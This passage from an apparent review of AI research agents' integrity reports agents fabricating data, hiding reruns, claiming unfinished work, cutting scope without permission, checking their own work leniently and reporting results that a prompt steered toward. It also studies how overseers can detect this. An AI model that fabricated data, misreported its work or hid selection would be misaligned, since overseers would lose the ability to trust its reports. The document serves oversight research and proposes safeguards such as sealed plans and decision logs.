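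Using part of a dataset to save time is an ordinary judgment call, and a score of 71% could be luck on a smaller sample. But a score of 100% when at least a fifth of the labels are wrong is very unlikely to have come from the data the system was given. Agent Laboratory also invented a dataset in a run that scored only 66%, too low to exceed the accuracy ceiling set by the wrong labels. In its logs, it gave faster training or prototyping as the reason. Agent Laboratory disclosed neither the subset nor the invented data in its papers, and The AI Scientist v2 sometimes left out the same information.

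The metric experiment used two versions of accuracy. Both have the form

weighted accuracy = (sum of weights of correctly labeled strings) / (sum of all weights)

where a string's weight is the number of different shapes in it for one metric and the number of different colors for the other. Neither is the obviously right choice. By mislabeling strings with many shapes or many colors, the researchers could make either metric come out lower. For a simple baseline model, for example, mislabeling colorful strings gave 67% on the shape metric and 62% on the color metric.

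Agent Laboratory mostly chose which metrics to report by their order in the prompt. When the prompt listed the shape metric first, the system reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including the ten in which the noise made it less favorable. A system choosing the more flattering metric would have switched in those ten. When the color metric came first, Agent Laboratory reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 reported both in 22 of 40 runs, but in 16 it reported neither and used something else, such as its training loss. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse. An arbitrary, unexplained choice of metric is still a problem for an overseer, since another run of the same system might report a different one.

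Newer models seem to avoid most of these failures. Yang, Liu and Xu (2026), in *SciIntegrity-Bench*, gave similar traps to seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of their scenarios uses the same kind of colored-shape datasets with random names. In the four categories that cover benchmark choice, peeking at test data, cherry-picking metrics and quietly simplifying the task, human annotators found two failures in 84 runs. Other findings about language models have also gone out of date. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 more recent models and judged that 44% had expired and another 34% had weakened. The percentages from Luo and colleagues are therefore not reliable estimates for a current agent.

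### Choosing which run to report

The remaining fault is selecting results after seeing them, which is harder to dismiss as a weakness of old models. Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 both try several experiments and use an automated scoring step to choose which one to take forward. Luo and colleagues took 20 projects, each with five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. A scoring step that ignored the test results would have kept picking the same candidates.

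| Candidate chosen, ranked by training and validation scores | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory: best | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory: worst | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2: best | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2: worst | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Each percentage comes from 200 selections. The test set is meant to estimate how a method will perform on new data. It can't do that once the system uses it to choose the method, because the chosen method scored highest partly by luck on those particular items.

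A stronger language model won't necessarily fix this, because the scoring step receives the test results by design. If the step that writes the paper receives only the winning experiment, it also can't disclose the others, however honest the model is. Whoever builds the pipeline has to give that step the number of candidates and their scores.

In a more recent case, the agents did the selecting themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, the research group Epoch AI's test of whether an agent can invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. That technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each got 3,000 hours of GPU time to come up with a method, test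 it against a strong baseline and write up the result.

Fable 5 and Sol both struggled to make progress, so they repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a high score by chance more likely. Owen and Bye report that, according to the transcripts, both models recognized that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores and went ahead anyway. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them in its write-up only in passing, and only for some metrics. Sol didn't mention its reruns at all.

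The agents had stated the problem in words, so these were different from the unnoticed choices that worried Breznau and colleagues. Owen and Bye don't claim to know whether the agents were cheating intentionally, confused or behaving incoherently, but in each case the agent had the information it needed to disclose the problem.

Fable 5's claimed improvement turned out to be noise. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the gain from SDPO. That fell to 15% when Epoch excluded the reruns and compared methods at similar training times, since Sol's method made training much slower. Owen and Bye report only the combined effect of these two adjustments, so we can't tell how much of the 20-point drop came from removing selection. They think Sol achieved the remaining gain by copying earlier methods.

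An adequate disclosure would have taken one sentence. Suppose scores vary between identical runs with a standard deviation of one point, and a new method is exactly as good as the baseline, which averages 50. The best of 20 runs will then score about 51.9 on average. An agent that reports "51.9, against a baseline of 50.0" appears to have found an improvement. If it adds that this was the best of 20 runs that averaged 50.0, the overseer can see that there was no improvement. But if it adds only that it "repeated some runs to check stability", it has disclosed the reruns, and the overseer still can't tell that 51.9 was the best of 20.

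Both agents also barely acknowledged the existing work that their own reasoning showed they had built on. They described their mechanisms in detail, even though these did little. GPT-6 Astra, a later model whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO. It searched the starting code for "SDPO", but its write-up didn't mention SDPO or any other earlier work as the basis of the method. Owen and Bye note that the Sol and Fable 5 write-ups weren't directly untrue, which makes omissions like these hard to catch from the text.

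InnovationEval covers one research problem and a few agents, so it can show that frontier agents report selectively but not how often. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often agents do something related, which is to exploit shortcuts specific to an evaluation. It found this in 16 of 252 agent solutions to AI research and development tasks, and GPT-5.5 produced half of those. These counts don't show whether the agents disclosed the shortcuts in their reports.

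### Claims that the run does not support

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that agents' papers often report results that aren't real, a more basic failure than selective reporting. They asked scientists, nearly all of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to 15 of their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Nine agents each wrote all 15 follow-ups, with no time limit and up to five rounds of revising their own work.

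The instructions set out the required conduct in advance, including that every number in the paper must trace to a log entry. A GPT-6 Astra judge then checked each paper, its code and its logs four times against a list of integrity criteria. A criterion counted as met if it passed at least three of these checks. Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed at least one criterion. A submission can appear in several rows of this table.

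| Integrity failure | Submissions out of 135 |
|---|---|
| The paper and the code do not match | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| The agent claims work it never completed | 68 |
| The agent used held-out data during development | 23 |
| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
| The agent misreported baseline results | 15 |
| Hard-coded results appear as computed ones | 2 |

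A single error is enough to fail, so the figure of 114 may sound worse than it is. If a paper describes a dozen decisions, and each description independently has an 8% chance of being wrong (the rate that Balaji and colleagues found for agents), the chance of at least one mismatch is 63%. The 90 submissions in the top row are 67% of the total.

Most of the failed submissions would also have failed a looser standard. When Lee and colleagues counted a submission as passing if it met 90% of the integrity criteria, 104 still failed, including all 90 from the six weakest agents, which met only 54% to 67% of the criteria on average. The other three agents did far better. GPT-6 Astra passed every criterion on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. Astra's lead may be somewhat inflated because it was also the judge, and a judge's preference for its own output is one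 of the few effects that Queen and Zou found to be stronger in newer models.

Some false claims came from careless checking. In one project, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but wrote a launch script that included them at only one. It then built a completion checker from the script's list. The checker reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, although four planned experiments had never started, and Fable 5 kept relying on it in later reviews. Lee and colleagues read 64 of the agents' full records and saw lenient self-checking of this kind in 58.

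In 21 of the 64, the agent had cut the work down without permission, by running fewer experiments, making an easier comparison or pursuing a narrower goal. Researchers often make such cuts, and often for good reasons, but an overseer would want to know about them. The agents were also poor at keeping the records that would reveal these cuts. In 128 of the 135 submissions, they omitted or inadequately completed required files, such as a timestamped plan, a training log for each random seed and a list of what the agent had attempted.

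### Pressure to finish

An agent may hide a problem because its instructions leave no room to report one. Yang and colleagues designed each of their 33 scenarios so that the agent cannot honestly complete the task and should instead stop and explain why. For example, a data file might contain column names but no data. Seven models attempted each scenario once, for a total of 231 runs. Annotators labeled a run "fail" if it involved explicit misconduct, and "flawed" if the work was unsound but involved no explicit misconduct. They labeled 36 runs (16%) "fail", and 34% of runs either "fail" or "flawed".

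Problems were most common when the agent lacked something it needed. When the task required a tool or protocol that wasn't available, 20 of 21 runs were flawed or failed. In one, the model Qwen had no key for an online service, so it wrote a fake reply from the service, with a message ID and usage statistics, and analyzed that. When the data were missing, 17 of 21 runs were flawed or failed. Claude received an empty table of sensor readings, reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows, and issued a maintenance schedule for four machines that didn't exist.

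In other runs, the agent noticed the problem but continued anyway. Gemini had to estimate the return on advertising for a retailer that set each month's budget as a fixed share of the previous month's sales, so sales affected advertising as well as the reverse. Gemini noted a possible fix in a code comment, dropped it, and reported a return of about 1,099%. Kimi found a sudden jump in a series of flame-speed measurements, split the data at that point, and presented the jump as two combustion regimes without considering that it might be a measurement error.

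The prompt in these runs put heavy pressure on the agents by forbidding them to stop, ask for clarification or report failure before finishing a report. Yang and colleagues reran the missing-data scenarios three times with these instructions and three times without them, for 63 runs in each condition.

| | With pressure | Without pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Completed with synthetic data | 36 (57%) | 35 (56%) |
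| Undisclosed fabrication | 13 (21%) | 2 (3%) |

The paper concludes that pressure hardly affects whether agents make up data but strongly affects whether they admit it. The second claim is well supported, but the first depends on whether the 13 undisclosed cases are among the 36, which the paper leaves unclear. If they are separate, removing the pressure also cut the number of runs with made-up data from 49 to 37. That reading fits the main results better, since the first round's 12 and 5 add up to the 17 problem runs in that category. Either way, people who write prompts for research agents can get more honest reports by deleting a few sentences that forbid the agent to report failure.

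Each trap had only three scenarios, and the researchers did the labeling themselves without measuring how often they agreed. All seven models now have successors. The missing-data result is still more useful than most, because the models and tasks stayed the same and only the prompt changed.

### Which failures better disclosure would fix

Some of these agents disclosed their choices too vaguely to be useful. Fable 5 mentioned its reruns only in passing. In many of the reports that Yang and colleagues read, the agent listed limitations in a separate section but did not adjust its main findings and recommendations. Better disclosure fixes this problem almost entirely. The agent has to report the number of runs and the spread of their results next to the claim they affect.

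Other choices were not disclosed at all, such as Sol's reruns, Astra's borrowing from SDPO and the subsets used in the older systems. Disclosure helps here too, but how much depends on the choice. A result from part of the data is usable if the overseer knows which part. A best-of-20 score is not much use even with a full explanation, so the agent should report the average instead. If an agent says that it invented its data because the file was empty, its report is honest, but the overseer learns nothing from it about the research question.

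Fuller disclosure does not correct false claims, and asking for it may not even reveal them, because an agent in Fable 5's position, with a checker reporting 41 out of 41, has found nothing to disclose. Someone has to compare the paper with the run, and Luo and colleagues found that an AI auditor does this far better when it has the logs and code than when it has only the paper.

A mismatch between paper and code may be a false claim, or a judgment call that the agent changed late in the run without updating the text. Lee and colleagues don't separate the two, so we can't tell how many of their 90 mismatches were hidden judgment calls. But contradicted numbers and unfinished work were so common that, for most of the agents they tested, falsehood was clearly a bigger problem than omission.

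False claims by agents may be quickly becoming less common. Claude Opus 5 met 60% of the integrity criteria, and its successor, Opus 5.5, met 90%. Across its 15 papers, GPT-6 Astra had no mismatches between paper and code, no numbers that contradicted the evidence, and one false claim of completed work. But the same model left SDPO out of its write-up. As agents make fewer false claims, true statements that leave out something important will probably make up a larger share of what misleads overseers.

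### Whether agents are worse than human authors

Human authors leave things out too, but none of these evaluations put human papers through the same checks. Luo and colleagues argue that selective reporting is a greater risk with AI scientists because they can produce many candidate results quickly and keep the best. This is plausible, and the reruns in InnovationEval are an example. But more opportunity to report selectively doesn't necessarily mean that AI scientists do it more often than humans, and Luo and colleagues did not measure how often human researchers do it.

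The little evidence available suggests that agents report their choices more fully than human teams do, since ForkSCOPE could recover more decisions from the agents' reports. The agents probably do worse on false claims.

Half of the submissions to *Into the Unknown* claimed work that the agent had never completed, and it is hard to believe that half of human-written papers do. But many human-written papers would probably fail at least one criterion if a judge compared every number with the original logs.

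An agent's transcripts can show overseers which runs it left out of its paper, whereas human researchers who drop a disappointing run often leave no record of it. Epoch could identify the reruns, and show that the agents understood what they were doing, because it had the transcripts. Overseers lose this advantage if they read only the paper, or if the agent keeps records as poor as most of those that Lee and colleagues received.

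## How far analytic choices and prompts move an agent's conclusion

Agents can draw different conclusions from the same data even when they invent nothing and report their numbers correctly. Some of the disagreement comes from ordinary judgment calls, and some comes from the prompt, which can bias those calls toward one answer while leaving each defensible. Several experiments from 2026 measured the size of this bias and where in the work it enters.

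### One dataset, five personas

Bertran and colleagues ran 4,946 analyses across three datasets, four language models and five personas, which are attitudes the agent is prompted to adopt. One persona was neutral, one expected the hypothesis to be false, and one expected it to be true. The other two were confirmation-seeking: they were prompted to find the strongest defensible support for the hypothesis, one more forcefully than the other. The datasets were the football data, the trial of AI assistance for programmers, and US election surveys, which the agents used to test whether television news ties people's policy views more closely to their stated ideology.

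Agents working on the same dataset had the same estimand but still disagreed. In the election surveys, estimates from sound analyses ranged from negative to positive, depending on the agent's choice of covariates, regression method, standard errors and election years to combine.

To decide which analyses were sound, Bertran and colleagues had another AI system, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the full transcript of every run and score it on 13 points, such as whether it had targeted the right estimand. It passed 3,303 runs (67%). The table shows its rejection rate for each persona, for all four models together and for the two models with the lowest and highest rejection rates.

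| Persona | All models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects the hypothesis to be false | 21% | 8% | 31% |
| Neutral | 23% | 5% | 29% |
| Expects the hypothesis to be true | 22% | 3% | 31% |
| Confirmation-seeking | 53% | 41% | 82% |
| Strongly confirmation-seeking | 57% | 48% | 84% |

Sonnet's rates may be low partly because it was favoring its own work, since it was both auditor and analyst. But every model's rate jumps between the third and fourth rows. The auditor clearly detected much of the biased searching.

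Bertran and colleagues report that auditing narrows the gap between personas' conclusions without closing it. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between the most skeptical and the most confirmation-seeking persona by 34 percentage points in the election surveys and 66 points in the programming trial. Bertran and colleagues don't say whether these figures cover all runs or only those that passed the audit. Someone can also get a report approved by rerunning the agent until a run passes. If 43% of strongly confirmation-seeking runs pass, this takes 2.3 attempts on average.

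Expecting the hypothesis to be true or false made only a modest difference by itself. The large shifts came from prompts that spelled out how to search for support, so they are better evidence that agents follow such instructions than that agents have their own biases.

### A stated belief and ten rounds of search

Miao and colleagues produced a large shift in agents' conclusions by adding a single paragraph of opinion to the prompt. They chose four disputed questions: how immigration affects support for the welfare state, how coffee affects health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass. For each question, they wrote two personas with opposing beliefs and ran 20 agents with each, 160 in all. They told every agent to analyze the data rigorously and did not ask any agent for a particular result.

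Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds and could see the results of all earlier rounds. It then picked one of its 100 models as its main finding.

On immigration, Miao and colleagues compared the agents with 42 human teams from the data that Borjas and Breznau had analyzed. For the same one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population, the pro- and anti-immigration teams' estimates of the change in welfare support differed by 2.8 percentage points on average. The estimates from agents with opposing personas differed by 2.0 points, or 72% of the human gap. But the agents differed more than the human teams in how certain their results looked, with a gap in *z*-statistics (an estimate divided by its standard error) of 5.7, compared with 0.6 for the human teams.

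Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real link with welfare attitudes. The opposing agents still reported opposing effects, 0.8 points apart, so that gap can't come from two honest readings of a real pattern. Gaps between personas also appeared on the other three questions, and the immigration gap persisted with a different model (GPT-5.4 in place of Claude Sonnet 4.6) and with the estimand fixed in advance.

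Most of these analyses passed review. An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 (86%), after another agent had looked for and repaired faulty standard errors and tests. People with PhD-level training in statistics reviewed 40 of the analyses, three reviewers to each, without knowing that an AI had produced them. In 31 cases (78%), at least two of the three passed the analysis. The AI reviewer's pass rates did not differ detectably between opposing personas, so neither persona's conclusions came from visibly worse work.

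These pass rates are less reliable than they appear. The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses, or 70%, but two reviewers who each passed three-quarters of the analyses at random would agree on about 62%. The human reviewers agreed with one another less often than the AI agreed with their majority. Since competent people disagree about which analyses are defensible, one reviewer's pass is weak evidence that an analysis is defensible.

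No reviewer saw the search, which is a more serious limit for an overseer. Each read a summary of the one chosen model, about as detailed as a published paper would give, and nothing about the other 99. A reviewer can judge from such a summary whether the model is reasonable, but cannot tell why the agent picked it.

### How exploration and selection each added bias

Because the agents logged every model, Miao and colleagues could split the final gap between personas into parts:

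final gap = gap in round 1 + (gap in round 10 − gap in round 1) + (final gap − gap in round 10)

Agents with opposing beliefs started with models that gave nearly the same results, so the first term was close to zero on all four questions. The second term, exploration, is how far their results drifted apart as each agent decided what to try next. The third, selection, is the extra distance between the average model in the last round and the one the agent chose to report. Exploration and selection both contributed substantially on every question.

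Exploration affected the agents' conclusions partly through the choice of measure. An analyst can measure immigration as a stock (the share of residents born abroad) or as a flow (net migration over a period). Both are defensible, but in this dataset stocks tended to give negative effects on welfare support and flows positive ones. The odds of a model using flows were 2.2 times as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration agents. Across all the choices that Miao and colleagues catalogued, the more a choice favored positive results, the more the pro-immigration agents tended to use it.

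For example, in one pair of logs, two agents with opposing personas ran almost the same simple regression and got almost the same negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent took them as consistent evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent suspected that lasting differences between countries had distorted them, and planned to add country fixed effects, which are terms that absorb such differences. Many economists would agree with the second agent. But country fixed effects did not generally help its side, since they made a negative result more likely across the thousands of models that the agents fitted. The agent's belief changed which result it thought needed a second look.

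Two agents that run the same analyses can still report different findings if they select different results. Suppose both fit the same 100 models to the same data, which contain no real effect, and the estimates spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. If one agent reports a model near the 90th percentile and the other a model near the 10th, their findings will differ by about 2.6 points, almost as much as the human teams' findings did.

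### When the prompt moves the verdict and leaves the estimates alone

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, found almost the reverse on the same immigration question. They ran two coding agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, 20 times each under three prompts. The first was neutral. The second began with a sentence saying that the agent believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy and therefore favored tougher immigration laws. In the third, confirmatory prompt, they asked the agent to choose, among defensible analyses, the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

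Under the neutral prompt, the agents' estimates stayed close to those of human teams, although Claude Code fitted about 53 models per run and the human teams about 16. The stated belief changed some methods but not the results. The average estimate went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents. The number of runs that supported the hypothesis rose from two to five out of 20 for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, but these increases could easily be due to chance.

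The confirmatory prompt also changed the estimates little. The share of Claude Code's estimates that were negative and significant rose from 19% to 26%, which is within chance variation. Yet Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 18 runs, up from two. Codex did so in five, up from three.

Alizadeh and colleagues distinguish a design layer, where the agent chooses its methods, from a verdict layer, where it turns many estimates into one answer. Suppose an agent tests whether six policies have negative effects and finds five negative estimates, two of them significant. It must report that the hypothesis lacks support if its rule requires four significant negative estimates, but it can report support from the same six estimates if the rule requires only one, or only that most estimates be negative. One of Claude Code's confirmatory runs settled on a similar rule, which counted 16 of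 18 estimates in the expected direction as support.

They attribute the flip to Claude Code avoiding committing to a rule. But the counts they report suggest that this explains little, since plans with an explicit rule fell only from 11 of 20 to eight, while verdicts of support rose by 16.

| Claude Code runs that supported the hypothesis | Plan stated a rule | Plan stated no rule |
|---|---|---|
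| Neutral prompt | 0 of 11 | 2 of 9 |
| Confirmatory prompt | At least 6 of 8 | At least 10 of 12 |

The left column follows from the totals. Most runs with a written rule still flipped. Some had adopted looser rules, and others apparently wrote a rule and then didn't apply it, since only two of the 20 confirmatory conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, compared with 10 under the neutral prompt. An earlier draft, *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, treats the decision rule as a separate layer between the design and the verdict. This division is more useful to an overseer because an agent can choose a lenient rule or ignore a strict one, and these failures leave different signs in the record.

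### Asking for a particular answer

*Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agents can be deliberately misused to p-hack, which means trying analyses until one gives the desired p-value. According to Miao and colleagues, ordinary prompts and directional framing produced only modest shifts, but explicit prompting could get past the agents' safeguards and make them inflate their estimates. An overseer can't assume that an agent trained to refuse such requests will do so.

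The experiments on real data can't show which answer was right, so *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) simulated price data for 50 hospitals, 18 of which had merged. After the mergers, prices rose by 7 to 10% in three departments and not at all in the other three. The true average increase by the end of the period was about 4.2%. A sound analysis that pooled all departments and months would find only about 2%, because the increases built up gradually. A judgment call could therefore halve the estimate even when the true effect was known.

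They gave the data to 14 models, along with a version relabeled as retail sales, and collected 2,160 responses. The user asked neutrally what effect the mergers had, or wanted to show that prices had risen, or wanted to show that they had not. Allen and Peterson measured each model's compliance with the last of these requests as

(neutral estimate − estimate under pressure) / neutral estimate

If a model estimates 2% when asked neutrally and 0.5% when the user hopes for no effect, its compliance is 75%. Newer and more accurate models often complied more, possibly because a model needs to know several ways of analyzing the data before it can pick one that gives the result the user wants. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all cut their estimates sharply.

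Fourteen models are too few to establish a general trade-off between accuracy and stability, and the four models named all have successors now. Allen and Peterson also counted a conclusion of "no effect" as an estimate of zero. A lower average could therefore mean smaller estimates, or similar estimates that the model more often reported as "no effect". In Alizadeh and colleagues' terms, the lower average could come from either the design or the verdict.

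A prompt can reveal the desired answer without asking the agent to produce it. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, gave Claude Code and Codex the data and code behind 54 papers and asked them to reproduce 221 results. Ten of the results could not be reproduced because material was missing, and the correct response was to say so. Both agents did this every time when they didn't have the original paper. When the researchers added it to the files, correct responses fell to 63% for Claude Code and 90% for Codex, because the agents sometimes copied the number from the paper.

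When the prompt also asked for results that matched the paper, the rates were 70% for Claude Code and 60% for Codex. The study attributes both agents' failures to this confirmatory wording. That can't be right for Claude Code, which did slightly better with the wording than with the paper alone. The wording may have hurt Codex, whose rate fell from 90% to 60%, a difference of nine attempts out of 30 (ten tasks with three attempts each).

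### Why the studies disagree about mild framing

Explicit requests for support moved the conclusions of most agents tested, though Codex in the immigration study was the main exception. The studies' results conflict for milder prompts, which matter more to most overseers because people write them without meaning any harm.

| Study | Mild prompt | What the study measured | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
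| Bertran and colleagues | Hypothesis probably true or false | Verdict and main estimate of each run | Modest |
| Miao and colleagues | A paragraph of strong opinion | One model chosen from 100 | Large |
| Alizadeh and colleagues, on immigration | A sentence of strong opinion | Average of all models, and the verdict | None detected |
| Allen and Peterson | User wants to show a result | Stated effect | Often large in the most accurate models |

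Allen and Peterson's prompt is the easiest to explain. Developers train models to be helpful, so telling an agent what the user wants is closer to giving it an instruction than telling it what it believes.

The disagreement between Miao and colleagues and Alizadeh and colleagues is harder to explain, because both gave agents a belief about immigration and data from the same survey series. The most likely explanation is that Miao and colleagues gave the belief more opportunity to influence the analysis. They reminded the agent of its perspective at the start of every round, told it to vary its methods widely, and had it choose a single model after seeing all the results. They also gave it a persona that encouraged it to trust its own judgment about which findings were credible. Alizadeh and colleagues stated the belief once and required their agents to write a plan before touching the data,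 carry it out as written and avoid tuning the results. They also told the agents that an earlier study had found no general effect, which may have pulled both groups of agents toward the same answer.

The two studies also measured different things. Averaging every model in a run hides selection, because an agent can fit the same 50 models under either prompt and report a different one as its headline result. Averaging would not hide differences in which models the agents tried, so the lack of any shift in the average suggests that these agents searched more evenly. This account fits the near-zero gap in Miao and colleagues' first round, where agents did not search repeatedly.

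Chance may account for some of the conflict. With 20 runs per prompt, a study can reliably detect a rise in support from 10% to about 50%, but it would usually miss a rise to 25%, the level Alizadeh and colleagues observed in Claude Code. The studies also used different models. Nobody has yet varied the reminders, the written plan and the final choice separately in one agent, so it remains a conjecture that room to search explains the conflict. Fixing the estimand does not explain it, since Miao and colleagues fixed the estimand and still found similar gaps.

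### What an overseer needs to see

If the conjecture is right, a mild opinion in a prompt may be harmless when the agent follows a fixed plan but harmful when it can try 100 models and keep one. An overseer therefore can't judge a prompt without knowing what the agent was free to do, or judge the final analysis without knowing the prompt.

**The prompt** includes everything the agent received: the persona, the request, any reminders during the run, and any documents containing the expected answer. Bertran and colleagues argue that researchers should disclose the exact prompts along with their code and data. An overseer should get the prompts from the system's logs or from whoever ran the agent, because a prompt can include an instruction to keep the prompt's purpose out of the report, as their strongest one did. If the safety team in the two-model example had asked the agent to "confirm that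 Model A is worse," anyone relying on the result would need to know that.

**The paths explored** are the analyses that the agent ran, including those it dropped. The final code may not contain them. Miao and colleagues, for example, asked each agent for a clean script that reproduced only its chosen model, so the script omitted the other 99. The overseer needs to know how many analyses the agent ran, how much their results varied, and what the agent changed after seeing an unexpected result.

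The dropped analyses and the details a report leaves out do not always matter. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the written method of one human team from the football study and let them settle whatever it left open. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own. When Alizadeh and colleagues had two agents reproduce a published immigration paper, the agents had to guess at four data-preparation choices that neither the paper nor its supplement described. Their guesses changed the sample by up to about 1,000 respondents. With the original code, both agents reproduced the results exactly, apart from one misprint in the paper. An overseer can't tell in advance whether what a given report leaves out will matter.

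The selection step covers why the agent reported one analysis rather than another, and whether it chose before or after seeing the results. Even when the stated reason is sound, such as "this model controls for differences between countries," the estimate may have influenced the choice. The overseer can check this by comparing the reported result with the distribution of results from every analysis the agent ran. Miao and colleagues propose a statistic for such comparisons, the m-value, which is the probability that another plausible analysis path would give a claim at least as extreme as the one reported.

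The agent should give the overseer the exact wording of its verdict rule, state when in the run it wrote the rule, and report the verdict the rule gives when someone applies it mechanically to the agent's own estimates. In Claude Code's confirmatory runs, an overseer who checked only that the plan contained a rule would have approved eight plans. At least six of those plans led to a verdict of support, which no run with a rule had reached under the neutral prompt.

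## Fixing the plan in advance and logging choices during the run

An overseer can check a report's claim that the paired test was the planned analysis only if the agent recorded its plan before it saw the results. An agent that waits until the end of a long run to reconstruct its reasons and rejected options will also forget some and may make up others. Disclosure therefore depends on a plan that the agent writes before it sees any outcomes and a log, kept during the run, of the choices that the plan left open.

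Human researchers preregister a study by depositing a timestamped plan before they see the data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template for studies whose subjects are AI agents. A research agent needs a plan for the research it conducts itself.

### What the plan should fix

The plan should settle every foreseeable choice that could change the verdict. For the comparison of models A and B, it might look like this.

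| What to fix | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Estimand | A's misbehavior rate minus B's, on prompts like these 200 |
| Exclusions | Drop a prompt for both models if either gives no answer after one retry |
| Primary test | Two-sided paired test on the discordant prompts |
| Corrections | Correct both rates for the judge's errors; divide the 0.05 threshold by five behaviors |
| Number of runs | One answer per model per prompt, judged once |
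| Stopping rule | Finish all 200 prompts and all debugging before counting any flags |
| Verdict rule | "A is worse" if p < 0.01 and the judge flags A more often; "B is worse" in the reverse case; otherwise "no difference established" |

A plan that specified only "an appropriate significance test" would allow both the paired and the unpaired test. The agent could pick one after seeing the p-values and still claim to have followed the plan. If the right choice depends on something the agent can't know yet, the plan can include a condition. For example, if the hand-labeled answers show that the judge's specificity differs between the models by more than five percentage points, the agent will correct each model's rate with separate figures.

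When the data already exist, the agent must not see the outcomes while it plans. The software it runs in can hide or shuffle the outcome column while still letting the agent write and debug its code. This works badly for a famous dataset, because the model may have learned the published results in training.

Approving a plan need not take the overseer long. *Harness-Driven Agentic Operation of Optical Pooled Screen Analysis* (Di Bernardo, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that runs an established pipeline for analysing microscope images of genetically altered cells. The agent takes each setting from the researcher's description of the experiment, a standard default or the data, and records the source. In the two runs whose records survive, it had to ask the researcher about only six of 212 settings in one and nine in the other. The researcher approves the full list of settings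 before launch, and the agent may not change the quality thresholds during the run.

### The analysis contract

Ashton designed the analysis contract for people who ask an AI assistant to estimate causal effects. She meant it to prevent invisible forking. In one of her examples, a health insurer wants to know whether a new approval rule reduced unnecessary scans, and its analyst tries four specifications in turn.

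| Specification | Estimated reduction | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison of before and after | 3% | Not significant |
| Adjust for age and sex | 5% | 0.08 |
| Also exclude emergency scans | 7% | 0.03 |
| Also keep only continuously enrolled members | 9% | 0.01 |

The team reports the last analysis and presents the exclusions as improvements. Each step is defensible. For instance, it makes sense to exclude emergency scans because the rule never applied to them. But the analyst could have decided to exclude them before looking at any results, and the p-value of 0.01 isn't adjusted for the three earlier attempts.

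The contract sets three conditions that the analyst must meet before the AI runs anything.

- **A method-data contract** lists what the method requires of the data and labels each requirement. If the data fail a "stop" requirement, the analyst must change the data or the method, or drop the causal claim. A "flag" calls for a sensitivity analysis first, and a "branch" leads to further requirements for particular designs.
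- **A data audit** checks the dataset against that list. If analysts do only one thing, Ashton wants them to plot the raw data, such as the outcome over time for the treated and untreated groups.
- **A pre-commitment statement** names one primary specification, the results that would make the team distrust its own finding, and what the team will disclose whatever happens, including every specification it tried.

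The "stop" label may be the most useful part for a research agent. Many of the agents Yang and colleagues tested kept going when their data were missing. A written stop condition gives an agent an approved way to end the task without a result.

Ashton adapted the contract from the analysis plans that researchers write before clinical trials and social science studies. She illustrates it with composite cases, and nobody has systematically tested it in the field. She expects organizations that reward favorable findings to treat their plans as revisable. She also warns that analysts who ask the AI whether the data meet the assumptions may get the answer they hoped for. To address this, she proposes a check that the analyst cannot carry out alone and a record of every specification attempted.

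### Sealing the plan and marking departures

A plan that the agent can quietly edit after seeing the results is worth little. Zhou and Yu (2026), in *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing*, describe a way to seal one with ordinary software tools:

1. Commit the plan, the code and other fixed files to a git repository, which keeps a history of every change.
2. Compute a SHA-256 hash of each file and list the hashes in a manifest. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the file.
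3. Mark that point in the history with an annotated tag, which stores its own creation time. Reviewers of Zhou and Yu's project refused to approve a start date partly because a simpler kind of tag does not.
4. Enter later changes in an amendment ledger and failures in a deviation ledger. Both are append-only, so nobody may rewrite an old entry.

A hash can show that a file has not changed since someone recorded the hash, but not when they recorded it. An agent that controls the repository and its clock could write the plan after seeing the results and then seal it. As soon as the agent seals the plan, the environment should therefore send the hash to a location the agent can't write to.

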